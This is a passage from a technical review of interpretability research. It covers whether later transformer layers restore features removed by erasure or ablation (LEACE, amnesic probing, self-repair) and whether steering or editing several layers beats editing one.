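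*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for complete removal, as far as linear probes are concerned. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as the usual cross-entropy, exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. This is because a linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class average. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

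$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions correlated with the class, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For $k$ classes, the method removes at most $k-1$ directions.

Even this doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Suppose that after the erasure, nine out of ten negative reviews score 1 along some direction and the tenth scores −9, while nine out of ten positive reviews score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. Yet the negative review scores higher than the positive one in 81 per cent of random pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that equal averages don't stop a linear score from ranking examples correctly.

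An MLP could use what is left. Two neurons are enough to compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),$$

which is 1 for nine out of ten negative reviews but for only one in ten positive ones. The layer after the edit could write this value along a new direction, where a linear probe would find it. Negative sentiment would seem to have come back from nothing, although the layer had only converted what the edit left into a form that the probe can read.

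### Part of speech in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether later layers recover a removed property. Their method removes a property from a model's activations and measures how the model's predictions change. They removed part of speech, in 12 coarse classes such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT. To do this, they repeatedly trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech and removed the directions these used, until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. They then let BERT continue and trained new classifiers at every later layer.

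When BERT's input included the word, later layers recovered most of the information removed by an edit in one of the first seven layers. Probe accuracy at those later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. For edits after the seventh layer, it fell by 17 to 46 points.

The result was very different when BERT predicted a masked word. After an edit at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, compared with about 32 per cent from always guessing the most common class.

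Computation in steps would explain this difference. The edit removed the part of speech but probably left much of the information about which word it is, and later layers can derive the part of speech from the word. When the word is hidden, BERT has to infer its part of speech from the context. But the edit also removed many directions, perhaps including some that later layers needed for that inference. Elazar and colleagues did not compare the later layers' contributions with those in an unedited run, so their results don't show whether any layer responded to the removal. They also warn that they removed only linear information.

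The effect of removing a feature at one layer depends on the removal method. A later paper, *LEACE*, repeated the one-layer edits on BERT with 18 part-of-speech classes. The older method reduced the number of dimensions in use by 360 without fully removing the part-of-speech information, while LEACE reduced it by 17. Word prediction suffered most from an edit at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE, whose edits before layer 8 had only mild effects.

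We would expect this pattern if later layers restore the part of speech after an early edit but too few layers remain to restore it after a late one. The pattern would also appear if only the last layers use the part of speech. The experiment measured predictions and did not test whether later layers restored the part of speech.

With the older method, removing random directions can reduce accuracy more than removing targeted ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) removed a word's grammatical relation, a property with 41 classes. BERT normally predicted 57.0 per cent of hidden words correctly. Removing 738 directions with the older method reduced this to 17.0 per cent, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 9.2 per cent. LEACE removed 41 directions and left accuracy at 48.2 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for its random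 control.

LEACE does so little unrelated damage that one can apply it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. An edit at layer 9 changes the activations that layer 10 receives, so an eraser fitted to layer 10 in the normal run may fail. The procedure therefore starts at the first layer, where it fits an eraser and applies it, then runs the edited activations through that layer and fits the next eraser to the result.

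Scrubbing part of speech raised LLaMA 30B's prediction error from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable from word frequencies alone. Pythia therefore lost more than the help that part of speech gives it, so the increase in error can't simply measure how much the model relies on part of speech. Scrubbing also doesn't show how much later layers write again, since it only keeps them from using what a linear probe could have read.

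### Rewriting in looped models

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times. The clearest example of rewriting in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) comes from Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times in a row. Its developers trained it so that the state at the end of every loop can be decoded into a prediction.

The researchers estimated how small changes at each layer affect the end of the loop, and used these estimates to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary. They then removed the direction for a concept the answer depended on. When they removed it only in the second loop, the model kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they removed it in loops 2 to 4, the model kept 71 per cent, so the concept did matter.

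In another experiment, the researchers replaced the concept with a different one, again only in the second loop. When this failed to change the final answer, the answer implied by the new concept had typically risen to rank 7 among all tokens by the end of the second loop. By the end of the fourth, it had fallen to rank 44, and the original answer was back in first place. The later loops had evidently derived the original answer again from the prompt.

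Removing ten directions in the second loop had a much larger effect, leaving only 6 of the 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions for random words left 87 to 97 per cent of answers intact in the three models tested, so the number of directions doesn't alone explain the damage. Wang and Reid conclude that the next loop can restore one deleted direction but not this wider part of the state.

The wider edit may have removed other concepts too, though. Its ten directions were those that together best reconstructed the state at each position, so they could represent ten different concepts rather than ten parts of one. Removing them may have removed the information the next loop would have used to derive the missing concept.

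Huginn-0125, another looped model, seems to keep a concept available by repeatedly computing it from the input rather than storing it. The model repeats a core of four layers 16 times and adds the encoded input again at each repetition. When Wang and Reid replaced this input with that of another prompt partway through, the final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. When they cut off the input from the eighth repetition on, the answer's median rank dropped from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition.

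An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once and has no separate path that feeds in the input again. If layer 12 derives a concept and someone removes it after layer 13, layer 12 can't derive it again. For the concept to return, a later layer would need weights that also derive it, or attention would have to copy it from a token that the edit missed. Wang and Reid also tested an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, as a comparison. It kept 72 per cent of its correct answers after the one-direction ablation and 64 per cent after the ten-direction one. But they edited it across a range of layers, so we can't infer from these results what happens after an edit at a single layer.

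### An interaction term in merged models

Developers can combine two specialised versions of a model by adding the weight changes from both training runs to the original weights. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured how far the activations of such a merged model differ from the sum of the two separate effects:

$$I_\ell = h_\ell^{AB} - h_\ell^{A0} - h_\ell^{0B} + h_\ell^{00}.$$

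The four terms are the residual streams just before layer $\ell$ in the merged model, the two specialised models and the original. Suppose the original has a score of 3 along some direction, the specialised models have 5 and 6, and the merged model has 9. Adding the separate effects, 2 and 3, to the original score gives 8, so the interaction along that direction is 1. The interaction is a vector that researchers can only calculate by comparing all four models, not a feature that a person has labelled, such as sentiment.

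Zhu subtracted the term from the merged model's residual stream at one layer and measured the term again at the end of the network. The model was a 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for code and for safety.

| Layer where Zhu removed the term | Length of the term at the end, compared with the normal run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

After the early edits, the term also pointed in nearly its original direction, with a cosine of 0.99. Zhu had expected a length of 30 to 95 per cent.

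By layer 3, few layers have contributed to the term, so an edit there may remove only a small part of what the whole network produces. The 84 per cent after layer 20 is more surprising than the early results, because only about eight layers remained to rebuild the term.

The later layers would have written most of this component anyway. The edit changes the stream but not the weights, which still reflect both training runs, so the layers still combine the two effects non-additively. Zhu also moved the stream the same distance in other directions and found that the later layers had no special tendency to correct a change along this one. Only this component came back, while the rest of the stream stayed different from the normal run.

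In the unedited model, about 69 per cent of the term after a typical layer came from passing on and transforming what was already there. Even so, removing the term early didn't remove most of it later. Later layers can still rewrite a term that is mostly inherited if every layer also adds something new that later layers can amplify.

### Self-repair

Self-repair means that later components change their behaviour after an ablation in a way that partly makes up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind on a factual recall task. To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how strongly its output raises the score (the logit) of the predicted token without passing through other layers.

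In one example, ablating layer 18's attention substantially increased the direct effect of layer 20's attention. The direct effects of most other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs, which normally lowered the predicted token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

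$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For many heads in later layers, the average was positive, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was even larger than the loss.

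Part of the repair needs no response from any attention head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the normalisation factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes the stream about 2 per cent shorter, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then falls by 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31 instead of 0.5. The other contributions count for more after normalisation, which is the reverse of dilution, but nothing has written the missing feature again. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and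 stop when that output is removed.

They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, at least in their true-or-false task. Most of the later units they examined already opposed the verdict in the normal run, in proportion to the signal from the neurons that carry the verdict. Removing that signal therefore reduces this opposition.

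These units responded linearly, which is evidence against a backup that switches on when the signal is lost, because such a backup should stay constant until some threshold and then jump. As the researchers weakened the signal and then reversed it, one neuron's effect on the verdict in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. Units whose input weights were better aligned with the signal's direction tended to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30 per cent, because the studies changed different components and measured different tasks.

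Such units can be hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A unit with a fixed response to the signal could behave this way. For example, a unit that adds 4 minus the signal contributes nothing when the signal is 4, so it looks irrelevant until someone removes the signal. The paper's method removes a main set of components and then looks for others whose own removal now matters more. In GPT-2, this recovered known backup heads for a task where the model has to work out which person receives something.

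*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one by one, the combined response of the backup heads grew, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. But when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input of selected backup heads, those backup heads hardly responded, so other components probably pass on the effect of the full ablation. The paper also measured repair in OPT and Llama models, but the amounts are not directly comparable because the size of the removed contribution differed between models.

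### Restoring the output or restoring the feature

These self-repair experiments ran ordinary language models on text, but they mostly measured effects on the output. McGrath and colleagues state that their results don't show whether later layers replace the missing features or only compensate for the lost effect on the logit.

In the straight-line model, suppose a feature reaches a later layer with a score of 4, and an ablation just before that layer sets the score to 0.

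| What the later layer adds | Score after the layer, normal run | Score after the layer, following the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Minus half the score it reads | 2 | 0 |
| Minus the whole score it reads | 0 | 0 |
| 4 minus the score it reads | 4 | 4 |

A layer that always adds 4 writes the feature without responding to the ablation. A layer that subtracts half the score does respond, because it stops subtracting 2. If the logit depends directly on the score, it falls by 2 instead of 4, and the self-repair formula gives 2, even though the feature is still completely absent. When an opposing component stops subtracting, the ablation has less effect on the output, but the feature doesn't come back unless that component also adds something of its own.

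A layer that subtracts the whole score would have erased the feature even without the removal. Only a layer that adds 4 minus the score both responds to the removal and restores the feature.

Few studies remove a feature and then measure what later layers write into the stream, rather than how the output changes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the effect.

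Patrawala and colleagues then changed the size of one layer's output in the next layer's input. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote a vector that pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, especially in early layers. This is closer to restoring what was lost than the self-repair results are. But a cosine between whole outputs doesn't show which features came back, and they caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

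For Llama 3.1 8B, they also calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. In pairs of layers with strong correction, they looked at the 50 directions that contributed most to the first layer's output, which together made up at least 15 per cent of its variance. Many responses were close to −1, which means the next layer cancels the change almost completely. Others were around 0.5, which means it enlarges the change by half. After a one-layer edit, some features may therefore return to their normal level within a layer while others move further from it.

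The part-of-speech experiments on BERT come closest to directly testing whether later layers rewrite a labelled feature, such as sentiment or grammatical number, but they don't include a comparison with the normal run. A better test would remove the feature completely at one layer of a current model, at every token that holds it, and confirm the removal with linear and nonlinear probes. It would then measure how much of the feature each later layer writes in the normal and edited runs. It would fit the feature's directions separately for each run, because the feature could return along a different direction after the edit.

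## Do edits at several layers work better than an edit at one?

Researchers often find that editing several layers changes a model's behaviour more than editing one. We would expect this if several layers compute the feature, because an edit at one layer can miss some of their contributions. But several edits may also have more effect because they add up to a larger total change. Or the single edit may fail because it is at the wrong layer, uses the wrong direction, or comes after the components that use the feature.

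### What counts as equal strength?

Suppose a researcher adds 3 units along a feature's direction after each of four layers. If no layer reacts to these additions, the final score rises by 12, so the fair comparison is a single edit of 12 units rather than 3.

Steering with four edits at different layers raises the final score no more than a single edit of the same total size. This holds whether the feature is carried in the residual stream or computed by several layers, because joint computation means that ablating at one layer removes only part of the feature, but it doesn't weaken a vector added there. A gain from steering towards a feature at several layers is therefore weak evidence that several layers compute it.

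Steering away from a feature is more informative. In the earlier example, the score is 2 after layer 4, and layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 1.5 and 2.25. A researcher can subtract all 6.75 units after layer 4, or subtract 2, 1, 1.5 and 2.25 after layers 4, 5, 6 and 7 respectively.

| Case and edit | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly computed, one edit of 6.75 | −4.75 | −3.75 | −2.25 | 0 |
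| Jointly computed, four edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplified, one edit of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplified, four edits | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6.75 |

A jointly computed feature stays at zero throughout only with all four edits. For an amplified feature, one edit of 2 units is enough, and adding the other three pushes the score far below zero. A useful experiment would therefore vary both the size of the single edit and the number of layers edited.

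Totals are harder to compare when the edits use different directions. Adding two vectors of length 3 gives a vector of length 6 if they point the same way, about 4.2 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. Researchers could match the sum of the lengths, the length of the summed vector, the resulting feature score or the damage to the text, and each choice could favour a different edit.

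If a feature's direction changes with depth, researchers can fit a separate vector $v_\ell$ for each layer. Adding all of these vectors counts their shared part again at every layer. Adding only the differences between neighbouring layers avoids this:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}) = v_L, \qquad v_0 = 0.$$

If the stream carries every addition forward unchanged, the total after each layer is exactly that layer's own vector.

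### Changing a fact in one MLP or in several

The question of whether to edit one layer or several first became prominent in work on factual editing, where researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the layers that most affect the answer. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the normal activations in one place at a time and measured how far the answer recovered. For MLP outputs, they restored windows of ten layers at once, and the effect was largest for windows in the middle of the model, at the subject's last token.

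The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only one MLP. It calculates the output this MLP needs at the subject's last token for the model to give the new answer, then adjusts the MLP's weights to produce that output. Since ROME makes this output strong enough to change the answer, a successful edit doesn't show that this MLP alone produced the original answer.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several neighbouring MLPs. It first calculates a target $z$ for the stream after the last edited layer $L$. Working upwards from the first edited layer, it then assigns each layer $\ell$ an equal share of what is still missing:

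$$r_\ell = \frac{z - h_L}{L - \ell + 1}.$$

MEMIT recalculates $h_L$ after changing each layer. Suppose $h_L$ is 6 units short of its target and there are six layers to edit. The first layer adds 1 unit. If later layers amplify this to 2, 4 units remain, and the second layer adds 0.8, which is 4 divided by the five layers left to edit. The target is the same however many layers are edited, which largely avoids the problem of unequal strength.

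MEMIT, which edits several layers, could store far more facts before the model deteriorated than ROME, which edits one. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing more layers, because MEMIT also solves for all the facts together, while ROME inserts them one after another.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that matter most in the noise experiment are also the best ones to edit, and found almost no relationship. Which layer they edited predicted success far better than how much that layer had mattered for the fact being edited. The result was similar for methods that edit five neighbouring layers.

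This is less surprising if the residual stream carries new content forward. An MLP that contributed little to the old answer can still write a new one, as long as later components read it when producing the answer. So a successful edit at one layer doesn't show how many layers computed the original fact.

### More layers or a stronger push?

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) varied the number of steered layers. Its method searches several layers for SAE latents that fire together on examples of an unwanted behaviour and have similar directions. At each layer, it averages the directions of the chosen latents, multiplies the average by a coefficient shared across layers, and adds the result to the residual stream. The paper compares this method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour.

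In one test, they used both methods to make text from Gemma-2-2B less toxic, editing the same one to four layers with a coefficient of −3 at each. They measured the drop in a toxicity score that runs from 0 to 1, and the ratio of the text's perplexity to that of unsteered text. A ratio well above 1 suggests the text is incoherent, and one near 0 suggests it is repetitive.

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer, drop in toxicity | CircuitSteer, relative perplexity | CAA, drop in toxicity | CAA, relative perplexity |
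|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.97 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.92 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that editing more layers helps only if the directions are aligned. However, they kept the coefficient at each layer the same, so the total strength of the edit grew with the number of layers. Four times as many layers roughly doubled the effect, and an edit at one layer with a coefficient of −12 might have worked as well. The result for CAA stayed constant as layers were added, which suggests that one layer had already removed nearly all the measurable toxicity and that further layers could only damage the text.

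Using the same coefficient also doesn't make the two methods equally strong. The average of 16 perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of 0.25, while the length of a CAA vector depends on how far apart the two sets of activations are. When the researchers tried seven coefficients for CAA at all four layers, only two kept the text within their accepted range of perplexity, but one of these reduced toxicity by 0.232, compared with 0.113 for CircuitSteer's best result. Coefficients between the whole numbers they tried might have given CAA a better balance between toxicity and perplexity.

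On Llama 3.1 8B, CircuitSteer's effect grew only from 0.082 with an edit at one layer to 0.099 with edits at four. The relative perplexity was between 0.06 and 0.10. Values this low suggest repetitive text, although they are above the accepted minimum of 0.01.

A test on the larger Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence that a stronger push isn't the whole explanation:

| Coefficient at each layer | CAA at one layer | CAA at several layers | CircuitSteer |
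|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.122 | 0.241 | 0.212 |
| −2 | 0.162 | 0.301 | 0.344 |
| −3 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.419 |
| −4 | 0.209 | 0.417 | 0.451 |

CAA at several layers with a coefficient of −1 reduced toxicity more than CAA at one layer with a coefficient of −4. On the smaller models, the multi-layer version edited three layers. If it did so here too, its coefficients added up to only −3. The effect of the single-layer edit was also levelling off, so strengthening it further would probably not have closed the gap.

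But the single edit may have been at a poor layer. The results table for this model gives perplexity only for CircuitSteer, so we can't tell whether CAA at several layers damaged the text more. And CAA did nearly as well as CircuitSteer here without any alignment requirement.

Editing more layers didn't always help. In Llama, an edit at one layer reduced sycophancy (agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed) by 0.193, while the full method reduced it by only 0.128. The single-layer edit also preserved fluency better, with a relative perplexity of 1.04, compared with 1.49 for the full method. But in Gemma, only the full method reduced sycophancy without pushing perplexity out of range.

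The evidence for alignment is also mixed. The method counts two latents as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream this is well above chance, but directions at that threshold are still almost perpendicular. Dropping the requirement slightly improved Gemma's toxicity result, from 0.075 to 0.088, with no loss of fluency. But it weakened both effects on Llama and ruined the text in Gemma's sycophancy test.

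Saadatinia and colleagues suggest that repeated edits stop the stream from returning to its normal course. They measured behaviour and fluency but not how much of the feature later layers wrote, so their experiments don't distinguish this explanation from one in which several layers compute the feature together.

### A test that could hardly detect steering

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from steering more than one layer. They steered Llama models to emphasise one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice, when answering questions about the climate. Results differed by less than 1 point on a 10-point scale whether they steered one, three, five or six layers, so they used a single layer in their main experiments.

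This scale was too coarse to measure the effects of steering well. Steering strength explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the scores, although a language model could detect differences when it compared steered and unsteered answers side by side. Even an explicit prompt to adopt a persona with a particular value raised the score for that value by only 2.2 points on average. A difference of just under 1 point between steering at one layer and steering at six could therefore be substantial.

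The direction of the edit made a clearer difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, Pan and colleagues measured how often the judge found more emphasis on the chosen value in the steered answer than in the unsteered one, then subtracted the average rate for the other three values. Ordinary steering at one layer scored 5.9 percentage points. The directions for the four values overlapped heavily, with cosines between 0.54 and 0.87, because they all also made the model more opinionated in general. Combining the directions to cancel this overlap raised the score to 14.0 points at the same layer.

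Giving each value its own layer scored only 1.5 points. That experiment tested whether separating the values reduces interference between them, so it doesn't show whether steering one value at several layers works better. But cancelling the overlap improved the results, which shows that a weak edit at one layer may need a better direction rather than more layers.

### A late direction added early

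*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares individual latents with a group spread over several layers. The researchers gave models passages in which a false answer replaced the correct answer to a question, then steered the models to answer from the passage instead of from memory.

In one experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the directions of eight selected latents from layers 24 to 28 were added at the last token of the prompt. On questions that the model had normally answered from memory, this raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 2.5 to 75.8 per cent. An earlier method steered many more latents, at six layers, but reached only 43.0 per cent, so the number of edits isn't all that matters.

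The eight latents together also worked better than any one of them alone, but it is hard to say whether the combined edit was stronger than the single ones. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each latent's maximum activation by 0.9 in the combined edit and by 2.0 in the single edits. If every direction has length 1, the strongest single edit added a vector of length 177. The lengths of the eight vectors in the combined edit sum to 313, but if the directions were all perpendicular, the combined vector would have a length of about 122.

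The researchers chose both multipliers by trying different values, so the single edits were probably not just too weak. However, they used the same multiplier for every latent they edited alone, which may not suit each one. They also tested latents at each of the five layers, so a badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation. The main gap is that the combined edit used more directions and more layers than the single edits. Adding all eight directions at one layer would separate the effects of these two differences.

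One result suggests that such an edit might work. Adding the direction of an important layer 28 latent at earlier layers had a comparably strong effect, so a feature that an SAE finds at a late layer doesn't necessarily require a late edit. But this result comes from adding the direction, so it doesn't show which layers write the feature in a normal run, or whether removing it at one of them would be enough.

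The latents most similar to this one were in neighbouring layers, and both their similarity and their effect declined with distance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pattern forms and acts mainly in layers 26 to 29. Several layers could be computing it jointly, but gradual amplification or re-encoding would produce much the same results.

A latent at layer 24 seemed to work less directly. Steering it made many heads in the next layer attend less to the answer in the passage, but attention to the answer increased in a later layer. The researchers infer that the latent activates other useful latents in later layers. If so, the model computes part of this behaviour in steps, and steering both the early latent and the later ones partly duplicates the same effect.

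### Was the single edit at the best layer?

Comparing an edit at one layer with edits at several is fair only if the single edit is at a good layer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many apparent failures of steering come from a poor choice of layer and strength.

They built their vectors with the method from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A language model writes a set of questions and pairs of opposing instructions for a trait. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between that layer's activations on answers given under the opposing instructions. With five pairs of instructions and 100 questions, each vector averages 500 differences.

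Many combinations of layer and strength worked well for some traits, but only a narrow range worked for others, and small changes in either setting then sharply reduced the effect. The best layers also differed between traits, and tended to be those where the differences measured at the end of the prompt pointed in similar directions. Using this pattern to narrow the search reduced by an average of 39.8 per cent the number of trials needed to get within 5 per cent of the best result.

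An edit at several layers is more likely to include a suitable layer than an edit at one. If 5 of a model's 26 layers are suitable, a randomly chosen layer is suitable 19 per cent of the time, but four random layers include at least one suitable layer 60 per cent of the time. The edit at four layers would then work more often, even if editing one well-chosen layer were enough.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports an especially narrow range of layers for steering persona traits. The researchers derived a separate vector from the output of each attention and MLP part and added it to that output. In a Qwen model, the effect was substantial only at the attention part of layer 20, or of layer 19 for a tendency to hallucinate. In a Llama model, it was substantial only at the attention part of layer 14. Because each part had its own vector, the test doesn't show whether the layer or the direction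 made the difference. But someone who had steered only a neighbouring layer this way might have concluded that the traits can't be steered from one layer.

An edit at one layer could do worse than an edit at several simply because it was made at the wrong layer. To rule this out, researchers would have to use separate data to choose the best single layer and strength for each behaviour, then compare that edit with the one at several layers.

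### An edit with no effect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a case in which steering at one layer had no effect. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a medical hazard. The model recognised 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Yet a probe could tell hazardous from harmless cases at every layer, and at the best one, layer 23, it ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time.

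The researchers trained an SAE on layer 14, the middle of the model, and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to the average values they had in the cases the model had recognised. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Doubling the values didn't help, and changing random latents had no effect either.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Testing this would have required measuring the hazard features after layer 14 with and without the edit, which they didn't do. Because they set the features to chosen values instead of removing them, later layers would have had to cancel or ignore the change to compensate, rather than restore a missing feature.

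The edit may also have been too weak. On average, 1,455 latents were active on each token, so the edit changed only a small fraction of what the SAE represented. The SAE was also trained on only about 63,000 tokens, all from the same 400 cases. The edited latents were associated with the presence of a hazard, which may not be what determines whether the model mentions it. Even the random control changed no result, which is surprising because replacing the stream with an SAE's reconstruction normally introduces some error. Measuring the stream immediately after layer 14 would show how much the edit changed it.

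Other single-layer edits did affect the same model. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for recognised and missed hazards, scaled it to length 1, and added it at a single later layer. This corrected 16 misses and disrupted 5 correct answers at layer 22 with a strength of 5, and corrected 19 and disrupted 4 at layer 23 with a strength of 10. At a strength of 1, the vector did no better than a random one, and the researchers did not test a random vector at a strength of 10.

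These edits rule out the idea that later layers always cancel a change made at one layer of this model. But they differ from the SAE edit in layer, direction and strength, so they don't show which of these made the SAE edit fail. They also left fewer layers in which compensation could occur. Basu and colleagues propose steering several layers at once to overcome compensation. If that worked, the reason could still be that the additional layers were better places to edit, or that the combined edit was stronger. A simpler first test would be to add the vector from layer 23 at layer 14, with the same range of strengths.
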